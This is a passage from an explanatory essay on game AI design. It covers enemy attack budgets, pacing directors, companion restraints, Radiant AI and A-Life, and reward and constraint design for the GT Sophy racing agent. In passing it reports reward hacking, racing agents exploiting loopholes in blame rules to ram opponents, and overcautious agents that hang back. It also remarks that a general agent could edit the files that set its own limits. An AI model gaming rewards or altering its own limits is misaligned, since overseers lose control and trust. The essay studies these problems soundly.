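The budget is only as good as its weights. A shove has a weight of 1 because somebody judged it nearly harmless. If a shove knocks the player into the path of two swords, the total of 9 is still within the limit, and the player is dead. The sum doesn't account for attacks that are much more dangerous in combination, so the designers still have to play the fights.

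Games differ in how strictly they restrain enemies. Tuts+'s *Battle Circle AI* contrasts *Batman: Arkham Asylum*, where enemies wait their turn, with *Dark Souls*, where they try not to get in each other's way but will still mob the player. Small developers also restrain enemies. Halstead (2025), in *Making Combat Feel Good*, found that the enemies in his game either piled onto the player or hung back awkwardly. He added tokens to limit the number of attackers and code to pick better positions for them.

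### Directors

An attack budget manages a single fight, while a director is a supervising program that monitors the whole game and adjusts what its agents do or what information they have.

Valve built its AI Director for *Left 4 Dead* to control the pace. Booth had noticed in *Counter-Strike* that constant combat is tiring and long quiet periods are boring, while unpredictable peaks and lulls keep people playing. The Director therefore estimates each survivor's "emotional intensity" as a number. The number rises in proportion to the damage the Infected do to the player, and also when they incapacitate the player or knock the player off a ledge. It rises when an Infected dies nearby too, and closer deaths raise it more. It falls over time, except while Infected are actively fighting that player.

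The Director takes the highest of the four numbers and runs through a cycle:

| Phase | Threats | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Full | Intensity crosses a peak threshold |
| Sustained peak | Full | After 3 to 5 seconds |
| Peak fade | Minimal | Intensity drops out of the peak range |
| Relax | Minimal | After 30 to 45 seconds, or once the team has traveled far enough |

During build-up on normal difficulty, a mob of 20 to 30 Infected attacks at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds, usually from behind. During the rest period, the Director creates no mobs and no new "special" Infected, which have abilities of their own. The fade phase gives the team time to finish a fight before the rest period begins. Without it, the team could spend the whole rest period killing the zombies that were already there.

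The Director changes how many zombies exist and where they appear, but not how they fight. A special Infected created before the rest period can still attack during it. Valve also exempted the bosses, the most powerful Infected, from the rest period because leaving them out disturbed the overall pacing too much.

The "emotional intensity" number is only a rough measure of what a player feels. A calm expert who kills zombies at close range will score very high, and a terrified player whom nothing has touched will score close to zero. The number is still accurate enough for pacing a game. Because the game uses the highest score, one struggling player is enough to give all four a rest.

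*Alien: Isolation* has only one monster, so its director has to control the pacing by moving that monster around. The director always has the player's location and tracks a "menace gauge". The gauge rises when the alien is a short walk away, when the player can see it, or when it is close on the motion tracker and could arrive quickly. It rises more slowly if the alien is near but behind a wall with no quick way around. When the gauge peaks, the director sends the alien to another area or up into the air vents. When the gauge has been low for a while, the director gives the alien a rough area to search.

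These orders have a priority that determines whether the alien finishes what it is doing or drops it at once. The alien then has to find the player with its own senses, and the player can still hide from or trick it. The developers also locked parts of the alien's behavior tree at the start and unlocked them as the player met certain conditions, so that the alien would seem to learn. None of these conditions involved events that led to the player's death, because players might then never have worked out what they were doing wrong.

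Game Developer concludes that the alien is never allowed to cheat, but some of the players in Švelch's study thought it cheated constantly. They called it "psychic" and objected that they were playing hide and seek against an opponent who knew where they were. Švelch analyzed 42 posts selected from three forums, so the study doesn't show how common this view was. The complaint was reasonable, though, because the alien's own code follows the sensory limit but the director guides it using information the alien can't sense. When a studio says that an agent has only certain information, it matters whether the programs directing it have more.

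In a later Game Developers Conference talk, *Growing an AI Director into a Full Adventure Director*, Mejerwall described how her team extended Booth's design to the whole combat experience of a cooperative action game.

### Ellie and the enemies who ignore her

Ellie follows the player through most of *The Last of Us*, a game that involves a lot of sneaking past enemies. A companion who blunders into view can ruin the player's plans. Max Dyckhoff, who programmed her, told a conference audience that "you can never hate Ellie", according to Kill Screen's *How Ellie’s pathfinding made you love her*.

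In early versions, she wandered off and picked fights with the infected, who kept grabbing her, and the player had to stop and save her. The team then made her stay close to the player. According to Panwar, the program chooses a place for her by drawing lines from the player to nearby spots and keeping the spots with a clear path. It then draws a line forward from each remaining spot, to avoid walls ahead, and a line from the player to the end of each forward line, to make sure nothing will come between her and the player.

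The team also had to restrain Ellie in combat, because once she could shoot, she killed so well that the game became too easy. The developers lowered her rate of fire, gave her an animation that made her look indecisive, and had her shoot at nonexistent enemies when she was off-screen.

None of this reliably kept her out of sight. Late in development, the team decided that enemies would not react when she ran ahead of the player. The game's directors, Bruce Straley and Neil Druckmann, had wanted something more realistic. In PlayStation LifeStyle's *Naughty Dog Talks Yet Another Alternate The Last of Us Ending*, they recall planning a small chance that an enemy would notice her if she bumped into him or walked right in front of him. They had recorded a line in which she apologized after the fight, but they ran out of time.

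This limit differs from a leash or a vision cone because it changes the enemies instead of Ellie, whose behavior is at fault. She still runs across an enemy's line of sight, but the enemy can't detect her. Her mistake no longer harms the player, but it remains in her code and would matter again if anyone let enemies detect her. This was probably still the right decision for a game that had to ship. An attentive player might laugh at a guard who ignores Ellie crouching at his feet, but would have minded losing the mission because of her much more.

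Ubisoft did something similar for the player's squad in *Ghost Recon Wildlands* (2017). Game Developer's *Why Friendly AI Cheat in Ghost Recon Wildlands* explains that enemies can't see teammates while the player is sneaking and unspotted, unless the player orders them somewhere exposed. The protection covers mistakes the squad makes on its own, while players remain responsible for their orders.

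Naughty Dog later worked on fixing the fault itself. Before the release of *The Last of Us Part II* (2020), its co-director Anthony Newman said that companions would rely less often on a mode that makes them invisible to enemies. Palumbo reports in *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI* that Newman also said hiding Ellie properly was difficult, because if she stayed far enough back never to be seen, players wouldn't feel they had an ally. In GamingBolt's *The Last of Us Part 2’s Friendly and Enemy AI*, the designer Emilia Schatz said that companions could now sneak in a way that the PlayStation 3's limited resources had made impossible.

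### Who can change the limits

A character has no action that changes any of these limits. The guard can walk anywhere on the navigation mesh, but he can't add the roof to it. Guard C can ask to swing his sword, but he can't raise the attack capacity or lower the weight of a swing. Even a planner that tries every sequence of a guard's actions won't find one that removes his leash, because no action has that effect.

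A character can still influence how a limit applies. The alien fills the menace gauge by coming close to the player, and the director makes it retreat when the gauge reaches a set level, which the alien can't change. Modders lengthened its tether by editing the game's data files, which they had spent months working out. The alien had no access to those files, but a general agent may be able to edit the files that define its own limits.

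## What went wrong when characters were given goals and left to find the means?

The guard who burned down the storehouse is invented, but real studios have built characters like him. Two of the best-documented cases are *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006), a fantasy role-playing game by the American studio Bethesda, and *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chernobyl* (2007), a shooter by the Ukrainian studio GSC Game World. Both studios filled a large world with characters who had their own goals and worked out how to reach them, then removed some of that freedom before release.

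### Hungry citizens in *Oblivion*

Townspeople in *Morrowind*, Bethesda's game before *Oblivion*, did little more than walk fixed routes. The Escapist describes one man who paces near his house and never goes inside. For *Oblivion*, the studio built a system called Radiant AI, which gives each character a list of goals known as packages. A package specifies an activity, a place and a time, such as eating at the inn at noon, but leaves the character to work out how to do it. Todd Howard, who led the project, said at the time that this gave the studio advanced behavior on a massive scale, because nobody had to script each character separately.

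A character who is due to eat but carries no food has to find some, and the nearest meal may belong to someone else. His responsibility score, which runs from 0 to 100, determines whether he will take it. In PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs*, Bacon_, who makes popular videos about the games, explains that anyone with a score of 30 or less will steal what he needs to complete an action.

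One of Bacon_'s videos shows Ohtimbar, a junior member of the Fighters Guild, complaining to an innkeeper about the town's harsh fines. While still talking, he crouches, creeps to a nearby table, and steals and eats some food as its owner protests. His responsibility is set to 0, which Bacon_ thinks was probably an accident. The theft can put a bounty on him. Characters can't go to jail, so he has to pay or resist arrest, and if he doesn't have enough gold, the guards may kill him. One wrong value can therefore get a hungry character killed, even when the game follows its rules at every step.

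The PC Gamer writer watched Shameer, a vineyard worker in another town, steal a colleague's lunch in the middle of a quest. Shameer's responsibility score is 30, and he would not have stolen the food if it were 31.

Violence works in a similar way, through an aggression score and a "disposition" score for how much a character likes somebody. Rimalus Bruiant has an aggression of 50, and his wife has 5. Someone also forgot to list him as a member of the Bruiant family, so he attacks the family dog with a hammer while his wife tells the player how much she loves dogs. Another man dislikes members of the Mages Guild, and his dislike grows with their rank. If the player becomes head of the guild, the man may attack them in the street. Characters who are supposed to be hostile may instead come over for a friendly chat if the player is famous enough.

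Bacon_ didn't work on the game, but these stories are among the most reliable about it because anyone can check them. The behavior is in the released version, and the editor Bethesda gave players contains the scores, including Ohtimbar's.

### The dead merchant

The most famous story comes from before the release, when nobody outside the studio could check it. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes Emil Pagliarulo, one of the game's designers, describing a quest that leads the player to a merchant who sells skooma, a drug. During testing, the merchant was dead by the time the player arrived. Addicts from the local skooma den wanted a dose and had none, so they were killing him for his supply.

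The addicts killed the merchant because their goal was to get skooma, he had some, and the game allowed them to kill him for it. Their decision-making didn't account for a quest that needed him alive.

Making the merchant unkillable would have saved the quest. Bethesda's 2025 remaster of the game does the same for four trainers, who could previously die before the player started the quests that require them. UESP's *Oblivion:Remastered Changes*, a page in a fan-run encyclopedia, notes that no script later removes the protection.

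Pagliarulo said that besides rescuing the merchant, the developers had to "consciously tone down" what characters did, because behavior that was funny and impressive in one place broke a quest in another. They also decided that characters should not steal from the player. A player who found a sword missing would probably have reported a bug rather than suspected a thief.

Other stories have weaker support. In one, a character whose job was to rake leaves had no rake, so he murdered someone who had one. In another, a hungry guard left his post to hunt, the other guards followed him, and the townspeople went on a thieving spree. The Escapist repeats both without naming anyone who saw them and advises readers to be skeptical of some of these stories. It adds that Steve Meister, a programmer on the game, confirmed that the team had to stop certain characters from attacking each other.

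A developer diary from before the release makes the rake story a little more plausible. Meister wrote in *To the Death, or to the Pain* that unarmed characters could fetch a nearby weapon during a fight, and that witnesses to a crime could leave a building to call the guards. Characters could evidently go and get things they lacked, but the diary doesn't show that one ever killed for a rake. It was also publicity for Bethesda's game, and stories about characters too clever for their own game make good advertising.

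Pagliarulo has also maintained that the team removed none of Radiant AI's functionality, which is hard to reconcile with the released game. The GamesBeat writer played it for more than 200 hours and could recall only one unusual event, a fight to the death between two archers. He felt that the characters had been "lobotomized". The discrepancy is partly explained if the team toned the characters down mostly by changing their data. A studio can raise responsibility scores and give every character food without deleting any code, and characters would then steal only where someone had left a low score, as with Ohtimbar. This does not explain the ban on robbing the player, which removed something characters could otherwise have done.

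### What Bethesda changed for *Skyrim*

Bethesda kept the Radiant AI name for *Skyrim* (2011) but gave the characters less freedom. According to PC Gamer, the scales for aggression and responsibility shrank from 0–100 to 0–3, and characters no longer seem able to commit crimes on their own. With four settings, a designer can learn what each one does. On the old scale, a character with a responsibility of 30 stole and one with 31 didn't, a cutoff that wasn't obvious from the numbers.

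Characters could still find means that the designers disliked. In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), Bruce Nesmith, the game's lead designer, recalls that an enemy who was losing a fight would sometimes decide he needed a better weapon. He would run to the treasure chest meant as the player's reward, take out the weapon and attack the player with it. Nesmith says this happened many times. The enemy's search for a weapon worked properly, but nothing in the program identified the chest's contents as the player's reward.

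*Skyrim*'s main addition was a central system that tracks what the player does. In PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing Todd Howard*, Nesmith explains that the designers listed about 30 actions for the code to monitor, such as stealing an item or killing someone. When one of these happens, the program goes through a list of possible quests and starts one if its conditions are met.

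If the player kills a farmer, the program can use its record of the farmer's relatives to start a quest in which one of them comes for revenge. A designer wrote the quest, and the system chose the moment and the relative. The relative didn't weigh up whether to hunt the player down. Howard liked this example when Nesmith and a colleague first showed it to him, but he asked for ideas that didn't involve murder, and they came back with the list of 30.

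Nesmith believes that Radiant AI is deeper in *Skyrim* than in *Oblivion*, and that people notice it less because it runs more smoothly. Players disagree, and Bacon_ is sad to see how much the studio toned it down. Nesmith and the players are judging different things. *Skyrim* reacts to the player in more ways, but its characters interact with each other in less surprising ways.

### The stalkers who could finish the game first

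*S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* takes place in the Zone, a poisoned area around the Chernobyl power plant where scavengers called stalkers hunt for valuable objects known as artifacts. GSC wanted the Zone to carry on without the player, so it built a simulation called A-Life.

No computer of the time could run every character in full detail. Dmitriy Iassenev, who programmed the system, explained the solution in an interview with Champandard and Kumar (2008). Characters within a set distance of the player, usually about 150 meters, are "online". They animate, make sounds, manage their belongings and find smooth paths around obstacles. The rest are "offline" and move along a coarse map of the whole world. A-Life tracks every character's position and switches characters between the two modes.

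If two enemies meet offline, they take turns, and a formula with a random factor determines the result without simulating any bullets. One may die or run away, or they may fail to notice each other. Stalkers on good terms trade instead. The player can hear about such events as news, but only if some character could have seen the event or what it left behind.

The early stalkers shared the player's ambitious goal of uncovering the mystery of the Zone. A stalker got a job from a dealer, walked to where an artifact might be, looked for it, fought whoever attacked him, brought the artifact back and sold it. Each completed job took him closer to the answer. Iassenev planned to add hunger and sleep, and to let characters solve the mystery before the player did.

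In the interview *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Clear Sky*, GSC's public relations director, Oleg Yavorsky, said the team had the system more or less working. Characters took missions, equipped themselves and could complete the game before the player did. But it was "all so chaotic" that the player could not tell where to go next. A character might already have been to a level and ruined the scene the designers had prepared there. The team disabled much of the system and, in Yavorsky's words, almost started again.

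Andrii Verpakhovskyi, a designer on the game, remembers a different problem. VideoGamer's *Original Stalker A-Life was once so advanced that players were constantly outsmarted* reports that he told Eurogamer the characters had the same sensory information as the player and kept beating the player in fights and at solving quests. Colleagues struggled to persuade Iassenev to leave some room for the player to have fun.

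All three men worked at the studio, and they agree that the characters were meant to compete with the player and were restrained in the released game. They disagree about how far the original plan got. Iassenev describes characters solving the mystery as something the team planned, while Yavorsky says it was nearly finished. Iassenev's account deserves more weight on this technical point, because he wrote the code and Yavorsky was promoting the next game. Verpakhovskyi was speaking many years later, and his story of an AI smarter than the average human has probably become exaggerated over time.

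### Moving the decisions to places

GSC's main fix was to move decisions from the stalkers to locations, which the team called "smart terrains". A campfire or a faction's base offers a job, and a stalker who accepts it walks there. Once he arrives, the smart terrain controls him for a while and assigns him tasks in order of priority.

| Decision | Early design | Released game |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go next | The stalker gets an artifact job from a dealer | The stalker gets a job from a smart terrain |
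| What to do on arrival | He searches for the artifact and takes it back | The smart terrain gives him tasks |
| When to sleep | His own need for sleep (planned) | The smart terrain assigns "sleeping" |
| Who solves the mystery | Any stalker (planned) | The player |

In GamesRadar+'s *S.T.A.L.K.E.R., part two*, Yavorsky gives the example of a stalker camp, where A-Life can summon stalkers from elsewhere in the Zone and make one the commander and another a guard. The camp will then have a guard whatever the individual stalkers would have preferred, which the original design could not guarantee.

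A second repair protected the story. GamesRadar+'s *Bringing the Zone to life* reports that the studio kept A-Life out of areas where major story events take place until the player had completed the event. A-Life then took over the area, and characters could move in. This limit holds whatever the characters decide, but it also kept the simulation out of these areas before the player's first visit, when it would have been most surprising.

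A third change, giving every character unlimited ammunition, removed a whole class of behavior almost by accident. While testing a planner, Iassenev had watched two unarmed enemies who both knew where to find a gun and ammunition. They ran to the guns, found them empty and raced for the ammunition. The loser panicked, and the winner wounded him and walked over to finish him off. None of this could happen in the released game, because characters never had to look for ammunition.

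Iassenev regretted some of these decisions. He still wanted to play a game in which characters had needs and satisfied them, and said that having a location assign sleep to a character was "not the same thing". He was happiest when he followed one stalker from level to level and watched him find an artifact, sell it and set off again, but the released game didn't include that behavior either.

### A-Life in the 2024 sequel

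*S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2: Heart of Chornobyl* came out in November 2024 with A-Life 2.0, a new version of its AI simulation that was supposed to have factions fight for territory and migrate across the Zone. Players mostly saw enemies appear out of nowhere. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Stalker 2 devs insist complex AI simulation of enemy patrols* reported that soldiers often appeared behind the player and attacked at once, and that roaming groups were more likely to walk into toxic waste and die than to get into interesting fights. A mention of A-Life had also disappeared from the game's store page, so some players concluded that the studio, GSC, had left the system out. GSC replied that it was there but broken.

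The fault this time was too little simulation. In Pure Xbox's *Stalker 2 Dev Explains 'Optimisation' Issues That Led To Buggy Xbox* (2024), GSC's chief executive, Ievgen Grygorovych, explains that A-Life needs a large area around the player and a lot of memory, and that the team had cut back to make the game run well. If a game creates a patrol 150 meters away, the patrol can walk into view. If the area is only 40 meters across, the patrol has to appear within 20 meters of the player, perhaps in the middle of an empty field. Grygorovych also admitted to ordinary bugs, including one he could not explain that dropped characters out of the sky.

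A year later, GSC gave Edge (2025) a fuller account. The original A-Life suited small, separate levels, the studio said, and would not have worked in one large world without loading screens. GSC therefore kept distant characters in a simplified "virtual" mode and added an A-Life Director, which works out which groups from nearby lairs might clash and then creates the characters at the edge of the player's view. GSC called this "a forced solution" and described it as a directed approach rather than the emergent simulation it wanted. So the director could have arranged an encounter that looked like two factions meeting by chance. The studio also acknowledged players' complaints that it had not been open about this at launch.

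The repairs took more than a year and a half:

| Date | Update | Change to A-Life |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.1 | Stops characters appearing behind the player; lets characters exist out of view |
| February 2025 | 1.2 | Repairs looting; keeps A-Life characters out of quest locations |
| June 2025 | 1.5 | Simulates life for all characters, wherever the player is |
| August 2026 | 2.0 | Adds more places for stalkers and mutants to contest; has stalkers loot bodies even when the player is away |

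According to Shacknews' *Stalker 2 Patch 1.1 notes bring first round of A-Life improvements*, the first of these updates fixed an "aggressive optimization issue" that had prevented characters from existing offline at all. So at launch, the part of the system that simulated the Zone away from the player had been failing. PC Gamer's *Stalker 2's 1.5 mega-patch just dropped and GSC says A-Life is back* reports that after the June 2025 update, players could meet a stalker, part ways with him and run into him much later somewhere else.

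As the characters became more active, their actions again conflicted with the story, as in the case of the dead skooma merchant in another studio's game twenty years earlier. GSC Game World's *Major Patch 1.2 is here!* lists a fix for quests whose logic failed because characters had died. GSC Game World's *Update 2.0 Back to the Zone* fixes a mission in which the player has to deal with a chimera, a powerful mutant. A-Life characters could kill the chimera first, which made the mission impossible to complete.

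Patch notes like these are better evidence than most anecdotes because the developer admits to a specific fault in a product that millions of people can inspect, and gains little by inventing one. But the notes seldom explain the cause, and a fault listed as fixed may persist. In April 2026, GSC announced that it had fixed the overpopulation of strong mutants in long campaigns, according to krezzin's *The Changelog Heap*, a fan's collection of the official notes. The August update again lists a fix for strong mutants overpopulating the Zone.

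### Cats, spaceships and a plague

Some well-known incidents look like characters pursuing a goal too cleverly but have a different cause.

*Dwarf Fortress* simulates a colony of dwarves in great detail. After a 2015 update added taverns, players found their cats dying. Tarn Adams, who programs the game, traced the deaths to alcohol that dwarves spilled on the tavern floor. Cats walked through it, and it stuck to their paws because of older code Adams had written to let creatures track blood around. The cats then licked themselves clean, and the game counted each lick as a full drink, a large dose for a cat. None of the cats had a goal of getting drunk. Adams reduced the effect and left the other rules alone, so cats could still pick up alcohol without dying of it. His account is unusually reliable because he wrote all the rules involved and could trace what happened through the code.

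In 2016, after an update to the space game *Elite Dangerous* introduced engineers who could modify weapons, players met computer-controlled ships with impossibly powerful guns. The developer, Frontier, said that a networking fault had apparently mixed up the statistics of different weapons, giving a rail gun, for example, which normally fires slowly, the firing rate of a pulse laser. Frontier removed the engineers' weapons from computer-controlled ships while it dealt with the fault. Some of the press reported that the game's AI had designed superweapons and begun to hunt humans, but the ships had only fired the guns they had. Frontier's statement said the error allowed the AI to merge weapons, which a reader could easily mistake for a decision by the AI.

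The Corrupted Blood plague of September 2005 involved even less decision-making. In the online game *World of Warcraft*, a boss in a new dungeon cast a curse that drained health and spread to anyone standing close by. Blizzard, the developer, meant it to stay in the dungeon. But players who fought alongside animals could dismiss an infected pet, travel to a city and summon it again, still infected. Shopkeepers and other NPCs then caught the curse and passed it on without dying, while weaker players died in seconds. Blizzard tried to quarantine the sick, but players ignored the quarantine. The outbreak ended after Blizzard restarted its servers and stopped pets from carrying the curse. Epidemiologists later studied it as a model of how people behave in an epidemic.

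In all three incidents, the story that spread fastest overstated how much the agents intended. Developers need the correct explanation to fix the problem. A studio that believed its spaceships were inventing guns would have spent its time on their decision code and found nothing wrong there.

### Three ways to repair a character

The studios made three types of repairs: they changed one case, removed a capability, or moved the decision to a central system. Hypothetical repairs to the skooma merchant can illustrate all three.

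Bethesda could have put a supply of skooma in the den. The addicts would have had no reason to go out, and nothing else in the game would have changed, but the next merchant who had something a desperate character needed would have been in the same danger. The studio could instead have made it impossible for any character to kill for goods. That would have kept every merchant safe, but it would also have ruled out any robbery that a designer might have wanted. Or the den could have handed out doses on a schedule, as a smart terrain would. Then no addict would have searched for skooma, and the designers would have known where every addict was when the player arrived.

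| Repair | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change one case | Less alcohol per lick in *Dwarf Fortress*; the chimera mission in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* | Similar faults remain elsewhere |
| Remove a capability | No stealing from players in *Oblivion*; no engineers' weapons for ships in *Elite Dangerous* | Good uses disappear with the bad ones |
| Move the decision to a central system | Smart terrains in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*; the event system in *Skyrim* | Characters no longer act for reasons of their own |

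Changing one case takes the least work if the developer can find the number or tag at fault, as Adams could, though a trained model may have no such number to find. This repair suits faults that come from a plain mistake, such as the dog owner's missing family tag, but works badly for faults that come from a general mechanism. As long as A-Life characters can kill monsters, any mission that needs a living monster is at risk, and somebody has to protect each one.

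Removing a capability covers cases that nobody has thought of, so it is the natural choice when one action causes trouble in many places. A studio can often do it narrowly. Update 1.2 of *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* helped characters pick the best weapons from corpses but stopped them from taking body armor and helmets, so they could still do most of their looting. A broad removal can take away good behavior too. Unlimited ammunition eliminated the race for ammunition, the best scene Iassenev's planner had produced.

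A central system gives designers the most control over the whole game, and both Bethesda and GSC ended up relying on one for the events that mattered most to the player. But a fault in a central system can affect much more of the game than a fault in one character. Ohtimbar's bad score affected only him and whoever was sitting near his table. When A-Life's spawning went wrong, soldiers appeared endlessly outside a village, one lair produced a massive number of characters, and strong mutants spread through the entire Zone.

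## How do designers steer an agent that learns?

When a hand-written character misbehaves, its developers can usually find the score, rule or action responsible and change it, as Bethesda and GSC did. A trained agent's policy, which turns its observations into actions, is a neural network of thousands or millions of numbers that training has adjusted gradually, so there is no list of rules to edit. A designer who dislikes the agent's behavior has to change what it learns from, train it again and check how it behaves.

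### What developers said in 2020

For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who created game agents: seven at large studios, four at small independent ones and six at industrial research labs. They recorded more than 21 hours of conversation and sorted the difficulties people described into themes. They found participants through other participants, so the sample is not representative of the industry, but the interviews describe the work in detail.

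Seven participants stressed the importance of the designer's control over the agent. Limited control was already a problem without machine learning. One designer at a large studio could do little to a behavior tree except reorder its blocks, and needed an engineer for almost everything else.

Learning added long delays. A designer who worked with reinforcement learning said each round took days: set a goal, train the agent, watch it, adjust some parameters and start over. Large commercial games often can't run faster than real time, because their physics degrades. One engineer's agent collected about five samples of experience a second and needed a couple of million, and a single experiment would have taken weeks.

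Three of the people who trained agents said that graphs of training statistics were a poor guide to how an agent would behave. A suspiciously high reward could mean reward hacking. Even a reward earned without hacking did not show that players would enjoy the agent, so one engineer preferred to ask, "Does it feel fun to play against?" Somebody had to play against the agent or watch recordings to find out.

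Training an agent to copy people avoids some of these problems, but one participant warned from experience that imitating players without guardrails could produce toxic agents. Reviews improved for a while, but in the long run the agents hurt players' opinion of the game.

At the time of these interviews, the lab participants were building demonstrations, not products. Jacob and colleagues could name few released games with trained characters, one being the independent game *Source of Madness*. Trained agents have since reached much larger audiences, but designers still have trouble controlling them, and researchers have tried several solutions.

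### Rewards and penalties in *Gran Turismo*

The most direct way to steer a learning agent is to change its reward. The best-documented example from a commercial game is Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a racing agent that Sony AI developed with Polyphony Digital, the studio behind the *Gran Turismo* series. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how it learned to steer, accelerate and brake, making ten decisions a second. It could get around a track after a few hours of training, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the paper's reference data.

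Speed alone does not win races, and a driver who wins by shoving others off the track may face disqualification. The team therefore added up several rewards and penalties, with weights that they tuned by hand:

| Term | How the game calculates it |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Meters gained along the center line, or nothing while off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course, multiplied by speed or squared speed |
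| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by squared speed |
| Tire-slip penalty | Grows as the tires slip away from the direction they point |
| Passing bonus | Distance gained on nearby opponents, with an equal loss when they gain |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | Squared difference in speed when the agent hits a car in front |
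| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for contact that is probably the agent's fault |

The last term applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, where the team left out the tire-slip penalty.

Several of these terms exist because a simpler reward failed. With only the progress reward, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points without the risk of overtaking. The passing bonus fixed this, but if it had only rewarded gains, the agent could have collected points by repeatedly falling back and passing the same car. Making the agent lose as much when an opponent gained on it meant that repeating this earned no net bonus.

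An earlier paper on the same series, *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that a fixed penalty for touching a wall either had no effect or made the agent brake fully and stand still, depending on the size of the penalty. The researchers switched to a penalty that grew with the car's kinetic energy, so the agent lost much less for a light scrape than for a crash.

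Collisions with other cars were harder still. In racing, human referees called stewards consider the circumstances and decide who was to blame. The agent could tell from the game's data that it had touched another car, but not whether it deserved a penalty. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the team's early agents, which lost points for every collision, were sometimes too cautious and braked when another car passed them. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone else to go by and then drove alone.

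The team next tried to punish only the collisions the agent caused. They considered training a second program to assign blame, but had too few labeled examples. So they wrote rules by hand, drawing on conversations with stewards. Every version left a loophole that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public match, in July 2021, its agents pushed Polyphony's drivers out of the way in a test. The drivers said such agents would be thrown out of the real event.

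Wurman and colleagues solved this by combining a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for flagrant cases. The small penalty applied even when the blame rules wrongly cleared the agent of ramming another car, but it was too weak to make the agent timid. To test whether these terms mattered, they trained agents without some of them, and the stewards and test drivers judged the results much too unsportsmanlike.

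The same reward could still produce different behavior toward other cars, depending on which opponents the agents trained against. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced anyone else. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually ended in a crash, so they kept away and raced poorly. The team trained the final version against a hand-picked mix of opponents. It was also skilled enough to race close to other cars without touching them. The early agents had seemed timid partly because they lacked that skill.

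GT Sophy lost the July team match to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70, then won an October rematch by 104 to 52. Its racing etiquette was still imperfect. At Sarthe in October, the GT Sophy team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

People also chose which trained agent would race. An agent's skills kept fluctuating late in training, so the team saved thousands of versions. Automated races narrowed these down, a committee studied the remaining candidates' scores and videos, and Polyphony's test drivers raced the finalists. At Sarthe, the team used one policy for the crowded first 2,100 meters and a more competitive one afterwards. The GT Sophy car in front still collided with a human in the first tight bends and fell to last place, then recovered to win.

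The agent later became part of a product, and the goal shifted from beating champions to giving beginners and experts an enjoyable race. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) dates the agent's first public release, on four circuits in *Gran Turismo 7*, to February 2023. It became a permanent feature that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. From March 2025, players could choose its car, track and settings in custom races, and version 3.0 followed in a paid expansion in December.

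### When the penalty is wrong

A simplified example shows why the *Gran Turismo* team had such trouble with collision penalties. Suppose that a racing agent can learn one of three driving styles. It earns 10 points for each overtake and loses a fixed number of points for each collision. The table gives the average results for a race and the total score under three possible penalties:

| Style | Overtakes | Collisions | Score, penalty 5 | Score, penalty 10 | Score, penalty 25 |
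|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming | 10 | 8 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Clean racing | 6 | 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Hanging back | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With a penalty of 5 points per collision, ramming gets the highest score, because the agent loses 40 points for its collisions but gains more than that by overtaking. With a penalty of 25, even two accidental bumps lose more points than overtaking gains, so the agent stops trying to overtake and passes only the cars that make mistakes. Clean racing gets the highest score if the penalty is between about 6.7 and 20.

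The designer can't calculate that range before training, because the table doesn't exist yet. Each guess at the penalty may take a long time to check, since GT Sophy needed 7 to 12 days to learn to drive in traffic. The range can also change with the track. If a narrow circuit raised the collisions in clean racing from 2 to 5, the penalty would have to be above 13.3 for clean racing to beat ramming and below 8 for it to beat hanging back, so no collision penalty would produce clean racing there.

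The designer probably knows how much contact is acceptable, for example no more than two collisions per race on average. On the original track, clean racing has the most overtakes of the styles that meet this limit, so the designer can choose it without deciding how many overtakes a collision is worth.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning turns this idea into a training method. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for game characters at Ubisoft La Forge, the publisher's research lab. The designer states the problem in this form:

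> maximize *R*(π), subject to *C*ₖ(π) ≤ *d*ₖ for every limit *k*

Here π is the agent's policy and *R*(π) is its expected total reward. *C*ₖ(π) is the expected amount of unwanted behavior *k*, such as collisions, and *d*ₖ is the most the designer will accept.

Training still needs a price for each behavior, but the program finds it. It gives each limit a multiplier, λₖ, and trains the agent to maximize

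> *R*(π) − Σ λₖ (*C*ₖ(π) − *d*ₖ)

If the agent exceeds a limit, the program raises the multiplier that sets the penalty for that behavior. If the agent stays below the limit, the program lowers the multiplier, though never below zero, so that the reward again has more influence on what the agent learns.

For the racing agent, let the limit be 2 collisions, start the multiplier at 0 and raise it by 1 for each collision over the limit:

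| Round | Multiplier | Style with the highest score | Collisions | Over the limit by | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Ramming | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | Ramming | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | Clean racing | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The multiplier settles at 12, inside the range that works. If it had reached 25, the agent would have hung back and avoided collisions, and the multiplier would have fallen by 2 each round until racing earned more reward than hanging back. In real training, the program adjusts the multipliers while the agent is still learning, so the designer doesn't have to train a new agent for each value.

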